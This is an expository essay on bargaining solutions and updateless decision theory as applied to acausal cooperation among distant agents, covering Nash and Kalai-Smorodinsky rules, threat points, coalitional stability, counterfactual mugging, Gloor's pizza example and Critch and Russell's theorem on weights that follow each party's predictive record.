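Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose two parties can gain 0.75 each, or either can gain 1 while the other gains nothing, and they can randomise between these outcomes. Nash's solution gives them 0.75 each. Then a new option becomes available that gives the first party 1 and the second 0.7. For any given gain to the first party, the second can now do at least as well as before, and usually better. But Nash's solution is now the new option, so the second party's gain falls to 0.7.

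Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution for two parties. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example, each could hope for 1, both before and after the new option appears. The rule gives each party 0.75 before and about 0.77 after.

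The choice of rule hardly matters for Alice and Bob. Kıbrıs defines a party's highest hope as the best it could get from a deal that left the other no worse off, which is 12.5 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob. The rule then gives them 11.30 and 3.85, almost exactly what Nash's solution gives. Treutlein defines it as the best a party could get from any feasible outcome, including those the other party would refuse. The rule then gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02.

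Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, mainly because of a case with three players, two of whom have the same utility function. Without a deal, the third player has a utility of 1 and the two like-minded players have 2 each, because each benefits from what the other does. Cooperation produces one extra unit of utility to divide between the shared goal and the third player's goal. Each player could gain at most the whole unit, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule splits it in half between the two goals, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, since two of the three players get only half the surplus between them. Nash's solution counts the gain to the shared goal twice, once for each player who has it, so two thirds of the surplus goes to that goal and the players get about 2.7, 2.7 and 1.3.

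This fits Oesterheld's hope that widely held values would get more from the compromise, but it makes the result depend on how players are counted. In a two-agent bargain, an agent that could pass itself off as two would raise its share from a half to two thirds. Cooperators who use Nash's solution therefore need a count of players that no agent can inflate.

Treutlein also disputes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is fairer than Nash's solution. He argues that splitting gains equally makes sense when there is a common currency worth the same to everyone, and that arbitrary utility functions have none. This seems right, but it means he can't claim that Nash's solution is fairer in that sense either. His case for it depends largely on whether other agents would choose it.

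### Why strangers might choose the same terms

People who can't communicate sometimes coordinate by choosing the option that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Treutlein suggests that Nash's solution could be a Schelling point for superrational agents. If an agent looks for plausible axioms and finds that they lead to a simple rule, this is some evidence that similar agents will do the same and find the same rule. An elaborate rule, or one that favoured the agent's own side, would be much weaker evidence about what the others are doing.

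One reason to think that Nash's solution would stand out is that several different routes lead to it:

- Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced the Pareto axiom with one of individual rationality, which concerns what each party could have without a deal, and got the same solution.
- Terje Lensberg, whose work Treutlein describes, replaced contraction independence with a stability condition. If some parties' payoffs are fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves, they should arrive at the payoffs they already had.
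- In a model where the parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after each refusal, there is one equilibrium, and it approaches Nash's solution as the chance of a breakdown approaches zero.
- Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, has no offers at all. Two players each make a single decision, based on beliefs about what the other will choose, and three conditions on how they form those beliefs are enough to produce the solution.

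Nakayama's approach comes closest to describing agents who never meet. But it assumes that the agents' beliefs meet certain conditions, and whether distant agents would form such beliefs is much of what we want to know.

Treutlein also notes that his literature searches found more than ten times as many papers on non-cooperative models of Nash's solution as on similar models of its rival. He concedes that this may be because Nash published first and is more famous. Humans wrote all of these papers, so they are weak evidence about non-human agents. He acknowledges that his argument is a judgement of psychological plausibility and not a proof.

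Superrational reasoning alone doesn't narrow the choice of bargaining solution much. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated, under which every action a player might take is the best one for that player, given what it indicates about the others' actions. Nash's solution qualifies when the disagreement point is everyone pursuing their own goals, but so does any other plan that leaves every player at least as well off as that. An agent that expects others to follow Nash's solution if it does has good reason to follow it, but the same expectation about the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give the agent equally good reason to follow that rule.

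Agents that agree on an outcome may still not know which actions to take. In Oesterheld's cake example, the useful outcomes required weights that produced an exact tie. A bargaining rule can pick one of the tied outcomes, which the weights alone can't do, but several combinations of actions may lead to it. If two agents have different combinations in mind, their actions may not produce the intended outcome, and one party can end up worse off than without a deal. Treutlein proves that this can't happen if the parties' utilities are sums of separate contributions and the joint feasible set is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches. He expects real cases of the problem to be rare.

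### When nobody knows who the others are

Alice and Bob know each other's goals and resources, but agents scattered across a large universe have to guess. Treutlein therefore gives every agent a type, which specifies its values and what it can do for each set of values. An agent knows its own type but not the others'. He writes *p*(*t*′|*t*) for the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any given other agent being of type *t*′.

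Let α be a plan that says what each type should do, and let *u*ₜ′,ₜ(α) be the utility that one agent of type *t*′ produces for an agent of type *t* by following it. With *n* agents in all, an agent of type *t* expects

EUₜ(α) = *u*ₜ,ₜ(α) + (*n* − 1) Σₜ′ *p*(*t*′|*t*) *u*ₜ′,ₜ(α)

The first term is what the agent does for itself, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else. Now let β be the plan in which every type simply pursues its own goals. Type *t* gains from the compromise α if

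*u*ₜ,ₜ(α) − *u*ₜ,ₜ(β) + (*n* − 1) Σₜ′ *p*(*t*′|*t*) [*u*ₜ′,ₜ(α) − *u*ₜ′,ₜ(β)] > 0

When there are very many agents, an agent loses little by compromising in its own location. It loses mainly because other agents of its own type also divert effort to other goals. The compromise is therefore worthwhile if the agent expects to gain more from the other types' help than it loses from its own type helping them. An agent that is certain everyone shares its values expects no such gain, because it believes there are no other types to trade with.

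Treutlein applies Nash's solution here using a rule from Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who raised each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability before multiplying the results together. The weight on a type's utility is then the type's prior probability divided by its gain. This helps with the problem of counting, because splitting a type into two identical types with the same total probability does not change the outcome.

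In one of his examples, everyone agrees that an agent has a three-quarters chance of being the common type and a one-quarter chance of being the rare type. Both types have the same diminishing returns. Acting alone, the common type expects 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. With the compromise, the common type expects about 0.92 and the rare type about 0.39. The implied weight on the rare type's utility is about 0.42 times that on the common type's. If both gains had counted equally in the product, the rare type would have done considerably better, expecting about 0.48, and the common type would have expected about 0.88.

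So far, both types have had the same beliefs about everyone else. But an agent may well think its own type is more common than other types think it is, if only because it knows of one example, itself. Treutlein considers two equally likely types, each of which thinks others are more likely than not to share its values. He compares two cases, one where utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on a goal and one where it grows with their logarithm. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows each type's gain from the compromise as a percentage of its expected utility without it.

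| Probability each type gives to another agent being of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the probability once the probability is small. Stuart Armstrong had noticed this pattern and called it the double decrease. To see why it happens, suppose raising a partner's utility by *x* lowers yours by *x*²/2. If you are each certain the other exists, each should raise the other's utility by 1 and lose 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2. Now suppose each of you thinks the other exists only with probability *q*. Each should then raise the other's utility by only *q*, losing *q*²/2. Each has a probability *q* of receiving *q*, worth *q*² in expectation,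 so the net gain is *q*²/2. Doubt makes you less likely to receive anything, and you would also receive less because your partner has the same doubts.

Logarithmic returns weaken the effect. The first few units spent on a neglected goal do so much good that spending them is worthwhile even if the partner probably doesn't exist. Treutlein connects this to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which getting any deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share of it. With a billion units, the gain falls roughly in proportion to the probability once the probability is small.

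The weights on the two types' utilities are equal throughout the table, even where the types do very little for each other. With square-root returns and a probability of 1/4, only a tenth of the expected utility that an agent produces goes to the other type, because the other type thinks that agents like this one are uncommon and so expects little from anything they do. Doubts about whether the others are superrational, or similar enough for one's choice to be evidence about theirs, reduce the gains from compromise in the same way.

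All these results assume that the agents share a prior and differ only because each has learned its own type. Treutlein calls this assumption unrealistic and warns that dropping it might reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

### What happens without a deal

Nash's solution is reasonable only if its disagreement point, the outcome if the two people fail to agree, is reasonable too. In 1950, Nash avoided the difficulty of choosing that point by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. That assumption fails for Alice and Bob, because each could help or harm the other's goals without consent.

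The natural choice is for everyone to pursue their own goals. If the parties' utilities are sums of separate contributions, this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own action. Treutlein would also expect this outcome if the agents' choices gave no evidence about one another, so it reasonably represents a world without superrational cooperation.

But an agent can improve its terms by making disagreement worse for the other side. In a later paper (1953), Nash let each player choose what it would do if the talks failed, knowing how this would affect the bargain. Treutlein calls the resulting disagreement point the threat point. In his example, two players get 3 each if they both look after themselves. With that as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives them 4 each. But player 2 can also threaten an action that would lower its own utility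 to 2 and player 1's to −3. With this threat as the disagreement point, player 2 gets 4.75 and player 1 gets 2.5, which is less than player 1 would get if they both looked after themselves.

Alice's power to destroy what Bob values now matters. If she threatens to use it, the disagreement point moves from 10 for Alice and 3.16 for Bob to 0 and −10. Nash's solution then gives Alice 13.74 and Bob 2.24. Measured from the new disagreement point, Bob gains 12.24 from the deal, so the relative weight on his utility falls from 1.92 to 1.12.

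Treutlein gives two reasons for leaving threats out. Carrying out a threat hurts the person who made it, so it is credible only if that person can commit to it in advance, which humans often can't. And rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, in which case threatening them is pointless. He thinks threats should matter even less between agents who can't communicate. But he admits that if imaginary bargaining is relevant to such agents, imaginary threats might be too. He also admits that superrational reasoning doesn't rule threats out, because the threat-based solution is also a dependency equilibrium.

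The first of these reasons is weak for programs that read one another's code, because one program can read another's commitment to punish. Tennenholtz's programs sustain cooperation this way. For such agents, the case against threats depends on whether the other side would refuse to give in.

### Subgroups that would do better alone

In a standard bargaining problem, either everyone joins the deal or there is no deal. Superrational agents could also cooperate with only some of the others. Treutlein calls an outcome coalitionally stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by cooperating only among themselves. The set of coalitionally stable outcomes is called the core.

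He shows that Nash's solution can fail this test. In his example, players A and B can each produce 3 for themselves, 2.5 for each of A and B, or 2 for each of the three players. Player C can produce 3 for itself, or 0.5 for each of A and B. Each player gets 3 by acting alone. Nash's solution gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67, although C contributes nothing to the others. A and B would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't help, because it gives the largest gain to C, who could gain the most.

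Sometimes no outcome is stable if we assume that anyone who is left out of a deal or leaves it goes back to pursuing their own goals. In another of Treutlein's examples, A and B get 5 each by pursuing their own goals, which happens to benefit C, who gets 15. If A and B instead pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each, but C gets only 5. C won't accept less than 15, and A and B won't give up 8 each unless the deal compensates them, but no feasible outcome satisfies everyone. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using everyone's pursuit of their own goals as the disagreement point, because it gives C credit for benefits that A and B never owed it.

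He proposes a harsher disagreement point. Each party gets the most it can produce for itself, plus the least it might get from the others when they form groups and make efficient deals within them. The others may leave a party out, but they don't harm it on purpose. He proves that when utilities are sums of separate contributions, at least one outcome is stable if the stability test assumes that outsiders behave this way. He also suggests that using this disagreement point would make Nash's solution stable.

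It doesn't do so in either of his examples. In the first, the new disagreement point is still 3 for everyone, so Nash's solution is unchanged and A and B would still rather leave. In the second, the new point is 5 for everyone. Nash's solution then gives A and B 7 each and C 11, but A and B could get 8 each without C.

If the disagreement point were itself a stable outcome, the bargain would be stable too, because a subgroup that couldn't improve on the disagreement point couldn't improve on anything better for everyone. In the first example, one stable outcome gives A and B 5 each and C 3. It is already Pareto-optimal, so parties who start there have nothing left to bargain over. A weighted sum that counts A and B equally selects this outcome only if C's weight is between a third and a half of A's. Those weights come from what A and B can do without C, not from the product of gains.

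## The view that weights should be set as if no one knew which world is actual

On one view, cooperators should set their weights as if no one knew which world is actual, and keep those weights after they find out. The timing matters because Alice had good reason to accept a weight of 2.5 on Bob's utility before the coin landed, but good reason to want a lower one after she received the 10 units. The argument for this view comes from work on updateless decision theory, which started with a puzzle about a single agent.

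### The counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines that you meet Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what you would do in situations that never arise. Omega has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and it asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

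Paying can't do you any good now. But before the toss, the policy of paying on tails had an expected value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Had you known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused, which would have made you pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the coin has landed. He adds that you will never meet Omega again, and that the coin was all but bound to land tails, so practically no version of you elsewhere collects the $10,000.

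According to the reference article *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. One could blame their circumstances, since they would have done well if they could have bound themselves to pay in time. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory in this way against other cases, in which agents who can't bind themselves make a series of choices that ends in disaster. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

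One reader of Nesov's post compared Omega to a neighbour called Bob. While you are out, Bob pays $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery. One of the two wins $10,000, but Bob's ticket loses, and he asks you for his $100 back. Some readers thought you should pay him. Others pointed out that you will keep dealing with Bob, and that the prize didn't depend on your willingness to repay him. Intuitions about Bob are therefore weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

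The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead, and people who never pay get nothing. In Nesov's game, someone who pays on tails is $100 poorer, and the only argument for paying is that the policy looked good before the toss.

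### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that would pay. It treats the agent as a program that takes its memories and observations as input and returns a decision. Each possible world is a larger program that runs the agent. Changing the agent's response to an input changes what happens in every world where that response matters, including worlds where Omega only predicts it.

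In Wei Dai's version of the game, the agent starts with $100. If it responds to losing the toss by paying, it ends up with nothing in that world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. The agent therefore pays. It has seen how the coin landed, but it continues to give each world a weight of one half. (These weights need not be degrees of belief, since they can also represent how much the agent cares about each world.)

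At first, Wei Dai had the agent work out the best response to whatever input it had received. He later changed this so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once. A comment on *UDT1.01*, a later post about the theory, explains that the original agent considered changing only its own move, as if its alternate selves were deciding independently, when it could have teamed up with them. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. For every policy *f*, the agent calculates

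EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

where *E* ranges over the possible histories of all the worlds the agent cares about, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent adopts *f*, and *U*(*E*) is its utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before looking at any input. When an input arrives, it does whatever the policy prescribes.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour that comes up. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. The agent starts with 1/2, and if the first ball is red, it then says 4/9. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The two methods differ only when what the agent does in one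 world affects another, as when Omega predicts the agent's response.

Oesterheld also recommends making decisions updatelessly. For a group of cooperators, the equivalent of choosing a policy in advance is to fix the weights in advance.

### Gloor's pizza

Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk post on how to approximate a compromise utility function applies this idea to weights under the name "updateless compromise", though he warned that this part of the post was probably confused in places. In its main example, two siblings have to share a pizza, and one of them likes pizza more and is much hungrier. Half each would normally be fair. But either of them could have been the hungry one, and if they had agreed on a rule before they knew, they would have done better to promise more pizza to whoever turned out to be hungrier. Under an updateless compromise, they follow that rule even if they never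 agreed to it.

Suppose a whole pizza is worth 10 to the hungry sibling and 4 to the other, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less. A fair coin decides who is hungry. If the hungry sibling gets everything, each sibling has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, for an expected value of 5. If they split the pizza equally, each has an even chance of getting 5 or 2, for an expected value of 3.5. Ex ante, before either knows who is hungry, both should prefer to give the hungry one everything.

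Now suppose they start bargaining after the coin has landed, and neither gets any pizza unless they agree. If the hungry sibling gets a share *s*, the gains are 10*s* and 4(1 − *s*). Nash's solution maximizes the product of these gains, so the siblings split the pizza equally and gain 5 and 2. Each party's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain, so the hungry sibling's utility gets a weight of 2/7 and the other's gets 5/7. With these weights, a whole pizza adds 20/7 to the weighted sum whoever eats it, so every possible split gives the same sum. As with Oesterheld's cake, the bargained split maximizes the weighted sum, but so do other splits.

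The siblings could use normalisation instead, but the result again depends on how much they know when they apply it:

- **Within each world.** Once they know who is hungry, one sibling's utility runs from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 4. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the first by 1/10 and the second by 1/4, which gives the weights 2/7 and 5/7 again. All splits tie, and half each is the natural way to break the tie.
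- **Across both worlds.** Before they know, each sibling's utility runs from 0, for getting no pizza, to 10, for getting all of it while hungry. The two functions already have the same range, so they get equal weights. The hungry sibling then gets everything, because 10 is more than 4.

Variance normalisation gives the same two answers if all splits are equally likely. The hungry sibling's standard deviation is two and a half times the other's within a world, but the two are equal across both worlds.

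The siblings can follow the updateless rule while still knowing who is hungry, just as Alice could keep to a weight of 2.5 after seeing the coin land. They only have to ignore which of them would now benefit from different weights.

In superrational cooperation, the sibling who isn't hungry corresponds to a value system that is hard to help. Gloor's example, which he calls Complicatedism, has priorities that few people share, and most obvious good deeds do nothing for it. Its opposite, Straightforwardism, has priorities that most other value systems share. Variance normalisation based on everything the agents now know gives Complicatedism extra weight, so that they take the rare chances to help it. Gloor's updateless version would normalise at an earlier "point of precommitment", when no one could tell which value system would be the hard one to help. Complicatedism then loses its extra weight,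 and the agents put more of their effort where it produces the most. Supporters of both systems would have welcomed this in advance if each had thought its own system equally likely to be the easy one.

### Who would agree in advance

The fair coin matters a great deal here. Let *p* be a sibling's own probability of being the hungry one. Giving everything to the hungry sibling is worth 10*p* to that person, and an equal split is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The first is at least as good as the second when

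10*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 2/7

so a sibling whose chance of being hungry is below about 29% should refuse.

The threshold equals the hungry sibling's weight in the later bargain. Compared with an equal split, the updateless rule gives a sibling an extra half pizza, worth 5, when hungry and takes away half a pizza, worth 2, when not. The sibling breaks even when the odds of being hungry are 2 to 5. The hungry sibling's weight and the other sibling's weight are also in the ratio 2 to 5, because the weights make half a pizza count equally whoever eats it.

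This makes one of Gloor's main worries precise. He argued that even people who have barely thought about other value systems probably have a rough idea of whether an updateless compromise would favour their own. If you commit because you suspect it favours you, you can't expect agents without that suspicion to commit too. Suppose both siblings know that the older one will be hungry 80% of the time. The older sibling expects 8 from the updateless rule and 4.4 from an equal split, and so will commit. The younger expects 2 from the rule and 2.6 from an equal split, and so won't. The older sibling's willingness to commit is therefore no evidence that the younger will agree.

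Gloor also suggested that small asymmetries can break the link between agents' decisions. In the pizza case, only a fairly large asymmetry would make either sibling refuse, because both gain as long as the older one's chance of being hungry is between 2/7 and 5/7. This range shrinks when there is less to gain. If a whole pizza were worth 9 to the sibling who isn't hungry, the lower threshold would rise to 9/19, or about 47%, and a slightly unfair coin would be enough to make one of them refuse.

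But agents may also reason differently when both would gain. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent's choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with those of other agents. If that is right, a likely winner who commits learns mainly that other likely winners will commit.

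A likely loser can still accept some deals made in advance. Before they find out who is hungry, the siblings could apply Nash's solution to their expected utilities, with the equal split as the disagreement point. The table shows what each would then expect, with the older sibling's number first.

| Chance that the older sibling is hungry | All to the hungry one | Equal split | Nash's solution | Older sibling's share when hungry, under Nash's solution |
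|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5, 5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 | all |
| 80% | 8, 2 | 4.4, 2.6 | 5.45, 3.02 | 68% |
| 90% | 9, 1 | 4.7, 2.3 | 5.23, 2.51 | 58% |

In every row, the younger sibling gets the whole pizza when hungry. When the chance is 80%, the older sibling gets only 68% of the pizza when hungry, and this concession is large enough for the younger one to agree. Both do better than with an equal split.

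Normalising across both worlds doesn't produce this concession. With the 80% coin, each utility function still runs from 0 to 10, so range normalisation gives them equal weights and leaves the younger sibling worse off than an equal split. If every split is equally likely, variance normalisation raises the weight on the younger sibling's utility to about 1.4 times the weight on the older one's, but it would have to be 2.5 times as large to stop the older sibling from getting the whole pizza when hungry. Gloor's proposal to normalise at an earlier point would therefore discourage the likely losers from cooperating, while a bargain struck at the same point could give them enough reason to cooperate.

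### How far back to go

The table also shows that the terms depend on how much the siblings know when they agree. If they agree when the odds are even, the older one gets the whole pizza when hungry. If they wait until the chance has risen to 90%, the older one gets 58%, and this share approaches one half as they approach certainty. Cooperators who want to act as if no one knew which world is actual therefore have to decide how much ignorance to assume, and distant agents have to make the same decision separately.

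Gloor doubted there was any true original position to go back to. One candidate is the moment a person first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of being updateless. But different people reach that moment at different times, and by then they already know a lot about their own values and how popular those values are. The extreme alternative is a "logical prior", which would describe an agent's uncertainty before it had worked out even the consequences of pure logic. Gloor admitted he didn't understand how this would work.

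The choice of starting point matters even for a single agent. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to those who would have paid. Suppose that before either appears, you assign probability *q* to meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is less than about 0.33. Someone who starts the calculation when Omega arrives can ignore No-mega, but has already updated on Omega's arrival. Someone who starts earlier has to estimate how common each kind of being is.

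Political philosophers use a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles of justice without the knowledge that would let them favour their own interests. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, show that it can be hard to keep these people ignorant. Suppose they are choosing a rule for the first generation, which could either save nothing and have no descendants, or save and be followed by a second generation that lives much better than the first. If the people behind the veil think their choice causes one of these outcomes, they can work out which generation they are in. They already exist, so their existence can't depend on their choice. They must therefore belong to the first generation, and they do best by saving nothing.

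Gustafsson and Mogensen solve this by having the people behind the veil treat their choice as evidence, but not a cause, of which principles society follows. Choosing to save is then a sign that the first generation saved, so the people choosing may belong to the better-off second generation. This closely resembles superrational reasoning, and it gives purely self-interested people a reason to save. But the solution works by stipulating what the people behind the veil believe. As Gustafsson and Mogensen note, Rawls openly said that the original position should be defined to get the desired solution. A philosopher building a theory of justice can do that, but superrational agents can't, because they already know their own values and can't stipulate what the others believe.

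Gloor also doubted that people could carry out an updateless compromise after learning that they were on the losing side. He thought superrational cooperation was hard enough already, and was inclined to leave updatelessness out of it. But he conceded that it might be reasonable to commit now to acting as if one had precommitted in the past, whenever further thought shows that such a commitment would have been rational.

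This leaves open which earlier moment counts, but it may still be useful where the answer is obvious. For example, siblings who share a pizza every week and are equally likely to be hungry can work out what they should have agreed to without a theory of logical priors.

### Insurance against never existing

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) considers an extreme version of the updateless view, in which every agent should honour an ideal trade agreement among all the values an agent could have had, weighted by their prior probability. On this view, an agent shouldn't update even on the fact that it exists and other possible agents don't. Armstrong argues that existing agents owe nothing to those who merely might have existed.

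His test is whether an agent could profit by changing how it makes decisions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a closed box with a large sum only if it predicts that the player will leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Players who follow causal decision theory take both the box and the visible sum, and end up with less money than players who take only the box. They would change how they decide if they could do so before the prediction. Agents who think about games like Omega's in advance have a similar reason to become agents that pay. But someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails can't profit from changing.

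Armstrong tests this with a variant in which Omega asks for the $100 because 17 × 19 = 323, rather than because of a coin flip. You might briefly be unsure whether the multiplication is right. It seems more sensible to check it first than to commit yourself to paying while you are still unsure.

Agents can usually protect themselves against bad luck by committing early, but they can't do this before they exist. As Armstrong puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." Suppose Omega tells you that there was a 50% chance that someone with values you consider stupid would have been born in your place. If the two of you could have negotiated beforehand, you might have agreed that whoever was born would do something for the other's values. But as soon as you exist, you can only lose from such an agreement.

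Armstrong allows some exceptions. You could gain by agreeing if you might be a simulation that someone is running to negotiate such a deal, or if a large network of agents had committed to the agreement and punished anyone who broke it. You also have something to trade for if the worlds in which you were never born exist too and you care about what happens there. He regards this last case as ordinary trade between agents who can't affect one another.

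Armstrong's argument shows that an agent that updates in the ordinary way has no reason to become updateless about its own existence, but it doesn't show that Wei Dai's agent is making a mistake. That agent judges policies by its original weights on worlds, so it has no reason to switch to ordinary updating either. Armstrong's appeal to profit will persuade only those who already measure profit by what they now know.

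For anyone who does measure it that way, Gloor's pizza example combines two kinds of luck that call for different treatment. Last week, neither sibling knew how hungry each would be tonight, so they could have made a deal then. Armstrong can accept that they should have, and that siblings who expect to share many more pizzas should make one now. But Gloor also mentions that one sibling may have been born with genes for liking pizza more, and the siblings never existed without their genes. They could have been ignorant of what their genes would do, as small children presumably are, but they could have insured against their tastes only if they were able to make an agreement while still ignorant of them.

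Armstrong's exception for other worlds matters more to agents spread across a large universe. Gloor notes that a value system that is hard to help in some places might be easy to help in others. If so, supporters who care about all those places can accept less where it is hard to help in exchange for more where it is easy. This is an ordinary trade that doesn't require anyone to ignore what they have learned. The updateless view requires something beyond such trades only when a value system is equally hard to help everywhere. If Complicatedism turns out to be hard to help in every civilisation, its supporters give up their extra weight and get nothing for it in any world that exists.

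## The view that weights should follow each party's record of prediction

Most of the deals discussed so far were between parties who agreed about the odds. Parties who disagree about what they will observe can also adopt a policy that later favours whoever predicted better. Each expects to gain from this policy because each expects to be the better predictor.

Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proved that every Pareto-optimal policy for such parties follows this pattern. They had in mind people, companies or states that jointly build a machine to act for them, but their theorem applies to anything that follows a policy on behalf of several parties.

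### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with another Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about what colour it will be. Alice thinks it is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, while Bob thinks it is 10% likely to be red and 90% likely to be green. Each knows what the other believes and wants.

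If they tell the robot to cut the cake, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Judged by their own beliefs, each then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer the bet.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Let *r* be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − *r* the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30*r*, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it is worth 20, whatever its colour. The robot therefore always gives the cake to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and always cuts it if *r* is in between. At exactly 2/3, the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving Alice all of it, so it could choose between them by colour, but Bob would then get at most half the cake, which is worth 20 to him. Alice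 has the same problem when *r* is exactly 1/3, so no fixed weights give both of them 27.

The colour matters even though nobody cares about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect anything else the two people do, but whoever holds the money needs to know it to pay the right person.

### The theorem and its proof

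In the general case, each party has its own model of the world, which gives probabilities for the initial state, how the state changes in response to the agent's actions, and what the agent observes. The models can differ in any of these probabilities, but they must share the same set of actions and possible observations. The agent remembers everything it has seen and done, and it can randomise. The parties know which policy they have chosen and know one another's priors, and hearing one another's opinions no longer changes their minds.

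Under these conditions, Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if there are starting weights *w*ⱼ such that the agent always chooses the action *x* that maximises

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(*o*) × Eⱼ[*u*ⱼ | *o*, *x*]

Here *o* is everything the agent has observed so far. Pⱼ(*o*) is the probability that party *j*'s prior gave to those observations, given the actions the agent had taken. The last term is party *j*'s own expectation of its utility if the agent now does *x* and then continues with the policy.

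A party's effective weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability its prior gave to the observations, rescaled so that all the effective weights sum to one:

*w*ⱼ Pⱼ(*o*) / Σₖ *w*ₖ Pₖ(*o*)

The agent uses Alice's beliefs to estimate how much an action would benefit Alice and Bob's beliefs to estimate how much it would benefit Bob, so it never has to form its own opinion about the world. Their records of prediction affect only how much weight each estimate gets.

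The proof starts with some geometry. Plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility (by her beliefs) on one axis and Bob's (by his) on the other. The agent can toss a coin at the outset to decide which of two policies to follow, and by varying the odds it can reach any point on the straight line between them. The set of points is therefore convex, meaning that its boundary has no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this set, so we can draw a straight line through its point with no feasible point beyond the line. The slope of the line gives the two weights, and the policy maximises

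*w*₁ E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂ E₂[*u*₂]

This step works even though Alice and Bob have different beliefs, because mixing two policies mixes each party's expected utility in the same proportions, whatever that party believes. Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one party without hurting the other would raise the sum.

Next, we can rescale the weights to sum to one and treat them as probabilities. An imaginary single agent faces a hidden coin, which lands on Alice's side with probability *w*₁ and on Bob's with probability *w*₂. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as her prior describes and the agent aims to maximise her utility. If it lands on Bob's side, his prior and utility function apply instead. The agent's expected utility is then the same weighted sum as before, so its best policies are the ones that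 maximise the sum for Alice and Bob.

The imaginary agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. If Alice's prior made them twice as likely as Bob's did, the odds in favour of Alice's side double. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on party *j*'s side is now *j*'s effective weight. A single agent with an optimal policy always does what is best given its observations, so it chooses the action that maximises the sum in the theorem. The denominator in the formula for effective weights is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice.

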